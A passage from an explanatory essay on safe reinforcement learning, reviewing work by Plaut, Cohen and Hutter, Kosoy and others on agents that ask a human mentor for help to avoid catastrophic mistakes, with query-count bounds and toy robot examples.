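| 1 | T^(3/4) | 32,000 |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 100,000 |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 534,000 |

When ten numbers describe each situation, the learner may ask on more than half of its first million steps. Its questions have to cover the whole space of situations, which grows quickly with each added number. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions.

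The learner also needs a perfect measure of similarity. If the plant-watering robot's measure put a cactus close to an ordinary plant, the robot would water the cactus without asking. Local generalization would then require a large L, and the guarantee weakens as L grows.

### How good the mentor has to be

In the 2024 model, if the mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, the learner can meet the target and be just as dangerous. Plaut and colleagues respond that people should provide an almost perfectly safe mentor for high-stakes applications, and perhaps avoid the application if they can't find one. That is sensible advice, but it means the theorem is most useful where somebody already knows how to do the job safely.

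The mentor doesn't always have to recognize danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may not see that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry out that sequence himself. Their agent relies on what the mentor does, so it can benefit from his habits even if he can't explain them, whereas a supervisor who watches and intervenes has to spot the danger in time.

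Help can also come after the mistake if a person can undo the harm. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that get stuck, for instance after pushing an object off a table. Its algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, and requests help if it enters one. In simulated control tasks, it needed less experience and fewer interventions than existing methods. But the algorithm learns about these states partly by entering them, so it doesn't solve the problem when nobody can undo the harm.

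Whether an agent can do better than its mentor depends largely on what it observes. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5. Their agent sees these rewards, and they prove that in the long run it takes the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. A learner that sees only the mentor's choices cannot tell which action is better. Mentee, an earlier agent, leaves exploration to a mentor but sees its own rewards. It also outperformed a weak mentor in an experiment by Cohen and colleagues.

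As β approaches 1, the pessimistic agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take, provided its models can detect such actions. This limits the improvement to choosing better among the actions the mentor sometimes takes. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy with a similar condition, which shows that an agent can approach optimal reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result also requires a finite number of states and of possible worlds.

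This condition fails if the mentor knows no more about the door than the robot does. An owner who has never opened it will probably go UP whenever the robot asks. A robot that copies him has no regret by Plaut and colleagues' measure, but if the workshop is there, the robot earns 0.5 less per step than it could.
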